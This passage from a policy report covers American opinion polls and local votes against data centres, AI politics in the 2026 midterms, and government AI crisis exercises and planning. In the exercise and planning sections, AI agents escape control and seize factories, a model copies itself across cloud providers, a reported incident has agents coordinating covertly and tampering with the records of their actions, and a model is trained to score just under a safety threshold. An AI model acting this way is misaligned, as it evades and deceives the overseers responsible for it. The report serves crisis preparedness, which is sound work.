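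Military AI falls outside most of these arrangements. The AI Act exempts it, the UN panel is not allowed to study it, and China's Interim Measures cover only services offered to the public. Military AI is therefore left to national military rules, the drafting in Geneva and the unwritten understanding from Shenzhen.

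## Public opinion, protest and elections over AI

If the claim about protest is right, people who fear a technology and have no say over it will protest. Americans were worried about AI by late 2026. In a poll of 2,140 adults conducted from 24 to 28 September by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was developing too fast.

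*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that about eight in ten Americans considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only half said so of innovation, and slightly fewer of competition with China. The administration's main argument against regulation therefore rests on a goal that the public ranks well below safety.

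Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, gave respondents four options for what American AI companies should do. Of those polled, 30% wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Most respondents (86%) supported independent safety standards, even if these slowed development.

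### How wording changes the answers

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five American surveys, all with random samples. Roser left out polls that anyone can sign up to answer, because they can be very inaccurate. In one such poll, a fifth of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% in a random sample asked the same question.

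More people were negative than positive about AI in every survey, but the gap varied widely. The table compares two of the five surveys with the AP-NORC poll.

| Poll in 2026 | Adults polled | Negative answer | Middle answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 22–28 June | 3,488 | 52% more concerned than excited | 37% | 9% more excited than concerned |
| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March | 1,397 | 55% expect more harm than good | Not offered | 34% expect more good than harm |
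| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 | 64% too fast | 27% about right | 8% too slow |

The negative share is almost the same in the Pew and Quinnipiac polls, but the positive share is nearly four times as large in Quinnipiac's, which had no middle answer. The comparison is rough because the questions differ in other ways, but it suggests that many people who choose a middle answer would answer positively if they had to choose a side, and that a headline of "only 9% positive" overstates hostility to AI.

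In the September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". People can be somewhat concerned about something they consider unlikely, so this figure does not show how many Americans expect a catastrophe. The same respondents worried more about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing it themselves (33%).

Poll questions that present a trade-off are more useful to lawmakers. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that 81% put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of innovation, while 14% chose the reverse. That is a lopsided result for such a question, although respondents were not asked how much of the American lead they would give up.

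Opinion is more positive elsewhere. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). In a 2026 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Familiarity with AI does not seem to reduce fear, since Gallup found the most fear in wealthy countries where many people use AI daily (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

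### Towns against data centres

Most collective action over AI in the United States has targeted data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run the models. They use a lot of electricity and often water, and neighbours blame them for higher bills, noise and pollution. Data Center Watch, a tracker run by the security company 10a Labs, counted 142 opposition groups in 24 states by March 2025. It estimated that over the previous ten months the groups had helped block $18 billion of projects and delay another $46 billion. Some of those projects would probably have stalled anyway for lack of power or money.

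On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, 21 of them in Ohio (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter. In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, residents removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. Ten Ohio towns and villages voted on charter amendments supported by the bipartisan group Conserve Ohio. All ten passed, several with more than 70% of the vote (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

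Across all the ballot measures, 77% of voters rejected data centres, and citizens rather than officials had started more than half of the measures (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). Measures reach the ballot where opponents are already organised, so these towns are not a fair sample of the country. But opposition was similar nationally, with 76% of voters in an NBC News exit poll saying they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

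A local ban on data centres is binding, and towns can enforce it by refusing permits. A ban protects a town's wells and prevents noise, but electricity bills there may still rise if the company builds in the next county and draws on the same grid. The ban also does not make any AI model safer. Of the effects that protest had on nuclear power, delay is the most likely here.

### Marches, strikes and violence

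Campaigns against the technology itself have been much smaller. PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers can show these systems are safe. In June 2025, about 60 people joined its demonstration outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing Google of breaking a promise on safety testing. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter making the same complaint. A London march that PauseAI helped organise in February 2026 drew a few hundred people. The 1977 demonstration against the French reactor at Malville was at least a hundred times as large.

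Strikes won more than marches did. Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Their new contract bars studios from making writers use AI, or from counting AI-generated text as source material in order to pay them less. The actors' union struck the same year and won rules on consent and payment for digital copies of performers. Both unions had enforceable terms within about a year of ChatGPT's release, before any Western government had a law in force on such models. Few American workers can use this method, however, because only about one in ten belongs to a union.

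There has been some violence. In April 2026 someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and a man threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. These were acts by individuals, on a far smaller scale than the thousands of raids and fires of the Luddite and Swing years.

### What AI contributed to the midterm results

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centres also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had held for many years (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026). In Georgia, Democrats gained a majority on the commission that regulates electricity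 companies for the first time since 1996.

It is much less clear how many votes AI moved. In the NBC exit poll, 56% of voters rated AI and data centres as crucial or major in choosing a candidate for Congress. When the AP Voter Poll asked for the single most important issue facing the country, about four in ten named the economy and three in ten the state of democracy (PBS News' *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). That leaves at most about three in ten for all other issues, including AI. Both results can be right because a voter may consider several issues major but can name only one as the most important. The AP question is the better guide to what decided the election.

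Concerns about the economy and AI also overlap. An organiser in northern Florida told Mahoney that utility bills and data centres came up almost every time he knocked on a door. A voter angry about an electricity bill might tell one pollster that the problem was the economy and another that it was AI.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were AI boosters, according to the magazine's earlier scoring of every member of Congress from AI sceptic to AI booster. This proves little without knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were also boosters. If most Republicans in competitive districts favoured AI, a bad night for the party would produce the same figure even if no voter had considered AI. The party had a bad night for other reasons too, and PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026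 midterm elections* (2026) describes most voters as exhausted and exasperated by Trump.

AI probably mattered most where one candidate could blame the other for a particular project. In South Carolina's Senate race, Annie Andrews called the Republican incumbent "Data Center Darline" and won a seat that few had expected to change hands. The local ballot measures are stronger evidence than any of these races, because those voters were deciding only on data centres.

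### The money on both sides

A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with a candidate. Super PACs concerned with AI spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Much of the money came from two networks with opposite aims. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

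Their most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

In the general election Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. Among close races, it spent the most in South Carolina, where Stan puts its spending at $4.8 million and White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counts nearly $4.1 million in AI money. Public First, on the opposing side, also had failures. It spent $960,000 on a Republican in Alabama who won his primary and then lost, though it helped to unseat a Republican in Colorado. About two-thirds of White's $250 million total came from the cryptocurrency industry, although the whole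 sum is often quoted as the cost of the AI industry's defeat.

These results don't show that the money had no effect. Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost, but that usually happens when a party does badly, whoever pays for the advertisements. Money spent on safe seats buys goodwill from people who will be in Congress anyway, and its effects would appear later, in votes on bills. Still, the threat of being outspent is weaker than it was. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

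### How the parties moved

Voters had no clear favourite on AI before the election. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. On data centres, however, an exit poll for the advocacy group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point lead among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). The group wanted to publicise that result, but it fits politicians' records. Newsweek found that the parties in Congress were close together on AI safety, jobs, regulation and national security, and far apart only on data centres.

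Democrats became bolder on AI. In September progressives had introduced a bill to ban AI that exceeds human capabilities, and Senator Bernie Sanders urged candidates to start talking about it (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). After the election Senator Ed Markey promised technology executives so many subpoenas that they would have to "plant new forests" for the paper. By early December the party was shifting its focus from data centres to the worst harms AI might do (Associated Press, 2026, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*).

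National Republican leaders changed less. Two weeks after the election, Trump was still warning in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, and the deadlines his task force added in December were voluntary. The clearest Republican shift came earlier, in Texas. On 21 September, six weeks before the election, Governor Greg Abbott, who had overseen one of the country's largest building booms, told the state's environmental regulator to halt permits for data centres. He still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium.

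A growing political divide over AI risk could make a federal law harder to pass. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives had this worry in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in 2026. YouGov recruits volunteers, so the levels may be off, but the change over time is harder to dismiss. The pandemic showed how quickly opinion about a shared danger can split along party lines, and an AI safety bill will still need Republican votes in the Senate.

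### The forecast of mass revolt

The forecast of revolt depends on AI destroying livelihoods on a huge scale, and employment data up to the end of 2025 did not show that happening. American unemployment was 4.4% that December, compared with almost 15% in April 2020. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab found in October 2025 that the mix of occupations was not changing much faster than it had when computers and the internet arrived. But Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found one warning sign in payroll records, which showed that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022.

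These studies describe models much weaker than those of late 2026, so they cannot rule out larger job losses since then. But if mass unemployment had arrived, it should have dominated the midterms, and voters who cited the economy in November mostly complained about petrol and grocery prices. The version of the forecast that predicts violence is still untested.

The milder claim, that people will go outside normal lawmaking, has been tested more fairly, and the evidence so far mostly contradicts it. Americans who opposed data centres circulated petitions, changed charters, recalled officials and voted. Kitschelt's account of nuclear protest would predict this in a political system that gives citizens so many ways to influence decisions. The Luddites broke machines after Parliament and the courts had rejected their appeals, whereas the residents of Piqua asked for their mayor's removal and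 got it. Local success gives people a reason to stay within the law. It is less certain that they would do so if the grievance were lost work, which no town council can restore.

### Binding rules on buildings, promises on models

Public pressure has produced binding rules, but nearly all of them concern construction. Towns passed bans, Texas halted permits, and the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for a pause on new data centres. Polls show that people are just as worried about the models, but the federal government has responded with a voluntary accord and a new name for the technology. Congress has more substantial bills, but none has passed. One reason for the difference is that planning boards can already refuse a building, while no American agency has a clear legal power to refuse a model.

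Restrictions on data centres could still affect AI models, because training them takes computing power. Goldman Sachs estimated that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned American capacity, Stanciuc reports. If those states blocked every project and no company built elsewhere, 55% of the planned capacity would remain, a loss of less than one doubling. The real effect would be smaller, since companies can move projects to other states or abroad and some of the largest sites are already under construction. A moratorium might delay AI development by months, but the towns that voted for one were concerned about their water and their bills, and nobody in government has a plan for using the extra time.

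## Exercises and plans for an AI crisis

None of the technologies in the earlier cases changed as fast as technology would during a singularity. COVID-19 did spread that quickly, but governments had dealt with epidemics before. Researchers have therefore tried to rehearse an AI crisis. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations for officials, executives and academics. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that AI companies were also preparing for the aftermath of a disaster, so some of the people who build AI take the forecast of revolt seriously.

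### How a tabletop exercise works

A tabletop exercise is a structured discussion in which people play decision-makers in an invented crisis. RAND's version takes two hours and needs 10 to 16 players and no preparation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts. They played the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on national security, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

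In the first turn, the players learn that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, but not who is responsible. They question an expert, argue over the options and recommend a response to the president. The second turn is set a week later. The players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking over factories. They recommend a new response and reconsider their first one. Note-takers record which judgments the discussion depended on, and which abilities and plans the players wished they had.

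Some games also have an umpire, who decides the results of the players' choices. In Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to build advanced AI, teams play governments and AI companies over several simulated years, and facilitators rule on whether their moves succeed. RAND's exercise needs no umpire because the organisers write both turns in advance.

### How the players responded

In 2024 the facilitators of Intelligence Rising reviewed 43 games played over four years. Races between teams tended to make the simulated world less stable. Players often negotiated international agreements but had trouble maintaining them. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. Most of these games predate AI agents that can work for hours, so they are better evidence about rivalry than about the technology.

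In Robot Insurgency, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter a Chinese move against Taiwan. If an AI had escaped control, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. The United States would have struggled to do both at once. Players found some measures that made sense either way, such as isolating suspect data centres, but they did not know which machines the government could shut down, or how. Some suggested asking citizens to destroy dangerous machines themselves, but others feared that this would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

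European officials had similar trouble. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks, and the government had funded its developer. Players spent time debating whether this was a national crisis and wished they had agreed on a threshold beforehand. They also had to trust the developer's account of the risks. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model that anyone could download, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer no longer solved the problem.

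RAND has also run exercises on other scenarios. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (*Infinite Potential*, 2026) ran ten exercises with 119 participants about the accidental release of a virus designed by AI. The participants' top priority was better early warning. Predd, Chessen and Smith (*Infinite Potential*, 2025) ran six exercises about a race with China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. Players who thought the winner would gain a first-mover advantage favoured aggressive measures that would bypass the government's normal procedures.

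The players were willing to take drastic steps, so little of this looks like rigidity. They lacked facts, plans and the practical means to act. In terms of the lag formula, they lost time working out what had happened before they could begin to decide.

### What the exercises cannot show

Exercises of this kind are a poor test of political dysfunction because they leave out most of the people who could oppose or block a decision. The players in Robot Insurgency advised a president who never replied. No court suspended their orders, no senator objected, and no company refused to shut down its machines. The players also faced no consequences, whereas a real official who cut off a city's electricity might face lawsuits, ruined businesses and an election.

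The designers' choices shape the results too. RAND chose to build Robot Insurgency around a loss of control, although nobody knows how one would unfold. The second turn is written in advance, so even an excellent decision in the first cannot prevent the events that follow, and the exercise cannot show which response would work. The note-takers were looking for abilities the government lacked, and the players had no budget limit, so a long list of requests was almost guaranteed.

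Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, objects that people start to treat exercise scenarios as evidence that the threat is real. According to Lawson, AI companies expect a major disaster, most likely a cyberattack, within 6 to 12 months, and debates about cybersecurity have followed the same pattern for thirty years. Lawson is right about probability, since rehearsing an event does not make it more likely. But the criticism applies less to the gaps that players find. If officials in an exercise do not know who has the power to shut down a data centre, they probably would not know in a real crisis either.

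Real incidents are better evidence than exercises of what AI agents might do. Chan and colleagues recount that in the Hugging Face break-in, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. This makes the premise of Robot Insurgency more plausible, although those agents did not take over factories and investigators could tell whose they were.

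Even an accurate exercise helps only if someone acts on its findings. From January to August 2019, US federal agencies and twelve states rehearsed an influenza pandemic in an exercise called Crimson Contagion. It exposed shortages of money and medical supplies, and confusion over who was in charge. The government had fixed few of these problems when COVID-19 arrived a few months later.

### Preparing abilities instead of predicting disasters

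Governments usually rank dangers by likelihood and harm, then prepare for those at the top of the list. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's list from 2008 to 2020, and the resulting plans did not allow for a disease that people could spread without symptoms. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI is even harder to predict. It proposes borrowing a method from defence planning, in which planners start with many different scenarios and identify the abilities a government would need in them.

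The scenarios have to differ from one another. Of the 15 scenarios that once guided American emergency planning, 12 involved terrorism, which skewed preparations. Mengesha and colleagues chose four kinds of AI crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. They divided each kind using three yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI has begun to improve itself, which gives eight combinations for each kind. They also listed 65 abilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as "contain" with "computing power".

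One of their examples is an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Suppose the model copies itself on a Monday, the developer notices on Wednesday and tells the government, and by Saturday the model has spread to five more cloud companies. To rate the ability to cut off the rented computers, a planner looks for the earliest moment when, all at once, the ability is needed, a well-meaning government would know enough to use it, and it could reach its target. That moment is Wednesday, because on Monday nobody knows about the copy.

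The planner then rates the ability as if the government used it on Wednesday. It would be very effective, because all the copies would still be in one place, but other customers might lose service. Next, the planner asks whether a competent government could improvise the ability before Saturday, when it would become less effective. If officials would first need a new law to compel the cloud company, they could not improvise it in time, so they would have to prepare the power in advance. The table compares this ability with calling together the responsible agencies. The dates and ratings are invented for illustration.

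| Ability | Can the government improvise it? | Effectiveness (1–3) | Side effects (1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off the rented computers | No | 3 | 2 |
| Call together the responsible agencies | Yes | 2 | 1 |

Which ability ranks first depends on the government's strategy. Under a "no-regret" rule, an ability passes if it is needed, at least fairly effective (2 or more) and free of severe side effects (2 or less), so both pass. If the government wants only decisive measures, it requires a 3 for effectiveness, and only the cut-off passes. If it will accept no harm to outsiders, it requires a 1 for side effects, and only the meeting passes. The planner repeats this for every scenario and counts how often each ability passes.

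In a pilot that ranked 13 abilities, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under most ranking rules. If that result holds up, a government could start on both before settling its disagreements about risk. But they were rarely decisive, and mobilising institutions met the decisive standard in only 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing an AI system already in use. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 abilities at once, with no substitute for any of them, so a government that prepared half might gain very little.

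These figures are illustrative, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. The pilot covered 13 of the 65 abilities, and the research team did the rating, with at most two ratings per ability. The method also assumes a competent government acting in good faith, which is what pessimists doubt. Such a government could use it to decide what to prepare, but not when to spend the money or how to get the plan through a divided legislature.

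### How a crisis can speed up decisions

In 2026 Chatham House, a British research institute, examined how earlier crises had broken political deadlocks. It found that the outcome depends partly on whether leaders present an event as an isolated failure or as a shared danger. People whom others accept as legitimate must also temporarily gain the authority to bypass the usual vetoes. They need existing legal powers or institutions to work through, because crises speed up the use of these but rarely create them. The changes last only if the main governments and companies have reasons to keep them.

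The financial crisis of 2008 met these conditions best. Banks were failing in all the major economies, officials understood how the panic was spreading, and central banks already had the staff and powers to intervene. The WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers within a day. It cost Britain's health service £92 million and led to reforms there, but it produced few international rules because no international body had authority over the problem. COVID-19 was far more destructive, yet governments disputed its origins, competed for vaccines and had only a weak World Health Organization to coordinate them.

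Three chosen cases cannot prove a general rule, and economists still argue over how well governments handled 2008. But the account also fits the Baruch Plan. The danger was recognised and the UN provided a forum, but neither great power had a reason to accept the other's terms. An AI disaster might leave one great power weakened and its rival ahead, giving them little reason to cooperate. Robot Insurgency suggests a further difficulty, since leaders cannot agree on how to frame an attack until they know who launched it.

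### Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

The concentrated authority that makes a quick response possible can be hard to take back. After the November 2015 terrorist attacks in Paris, France declared a state of emergency that let officials search homes and confine people without a judge's prior approval. Parliament extended it six times. When it ended two years later, a new law had made versions of several of its powers permanent. In the United States, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 every year since.

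Expiry dates on emergency powers sometimes work. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 ended on schedule in March 2022, probably in part because few people wanted to keep them once the danger had passed.

AI makes emergency powers more dangerous in two ways. Chan and colleagues warn that a government with the power to slow AI research could slow every company except a favourite. They also point out that a government that automates its work needs less cooperation from people. An official who wants to keep emergency powers usually depends on thousands of civil servants, soldiers and police officers, some of whom may refuse. Replacing them with AI systems that obeyed every order would remove that check.

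### Rules that wait for a measurement

Governments could act faster by passing a rule now that takes effect when tests show that AI has reached a certain capability. Bank regulators already use such a trigger. They score the largest banks on their importance to the world's financial system, and a bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital. A similar AI law might require stronger safeguards, or a pause in automated research, once models could do a given share of that research.

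Passing a rule in advance, to be activated when a capability reaches a set threshold, removes the need for a new vote after the evidence arrives. If officials needed one month to confirm a result and activate the rule, a capability that doubles every 3.6 months would grow about 1.2-fold in that time, compared with 102-fold during a 24-month legislative process. The legislature still has to pass the rule, but it can do so while the costs are hypothetical and nobody knows which company will reach the threshold first.

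The remaining obstacle is disagreement over the measurement. AI companies have already adopted voluntary triggers, called if-then commitments, which require extra safeguards when a model gains a dangerous ability. Their thresholds differ, and Mengesha and colleagues report that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. Competition also weakens these commitments. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has made any slowdown depend on whether its rivals take verifiable measures. A legal trigger would therefore need independent testers with access to unreleased models. Even then, a company could train a model to score just below the threshold, as a bank can rearrange its business to lower its score.

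### Standing powers with an end date

A legislature can also give officials emergency powers before a crisis, such as the halting orders in the SAFE AI Act. Players repeatedly found that nobody knew who could order a shutdown, and granting these powers in advance addresses that gap. It would also make incident reports more useful, since an agency that learns of a runaway model can do little without the power to contain it.

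Someone must still decide that an emergency exists, and the European officials lost time deciding this. The power also has to end, and an expiry date does little to limit it if the person who holds the power can renew it alone, as the American emergency over Iran shows. Requiring the legislature to vote for each extension is safer, but France's parliament approved all six. A stricter design would limit the number of extensions or require a larger majority for each one, at the risk of ending the power during a real danger. A halting order could be much narrower than a general emergency. It might apply to one model for 30 days, with a court hearing during that time, to limit the damage from a mistaken or corrupt order.

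### AI tools inside government

AI might speed up the response to a crisis as well as the crisis itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends building AI tools for analysis, negotiation and advice before an intelligence explosion begins, and removing procedures that make it needlessly hard for officials to use them. Such tools could ease the shortage of expert time by summarising incident reports, comparing drafts of a law or looking for a compromise that several parties would accept.

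They would not shorten the time people need to agree, or the notice periods and hearings that the law requires. Suppose a law takes 24 months, including six for research and drafting. If AI reduced those six months to almost nothing, the law would still take 18. A capability with the same doubling time would grow 32-fold in that period instead of 102-fold. That is an improvement, but the law would still come late. Legislators could also shorten the hearings, but opponents would then have less time to point out mistakes.

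Officials must also be able to tell when the tools are wrong. *CFG's AI preparedness*, a set of policy options for Europe, recommends hiring AI experts at close to industry pay, because its other proposals all depend on having technical staff in government. Without such staff, a regulator might rely on a company's model to judge that company's safety. The tools could also fail during a crisis. Players in one run of Robot Insurgency realised that a rogue AI would probably have compromised the communications they were counting on, so a government that adopts AI tools needs a way to work without them.
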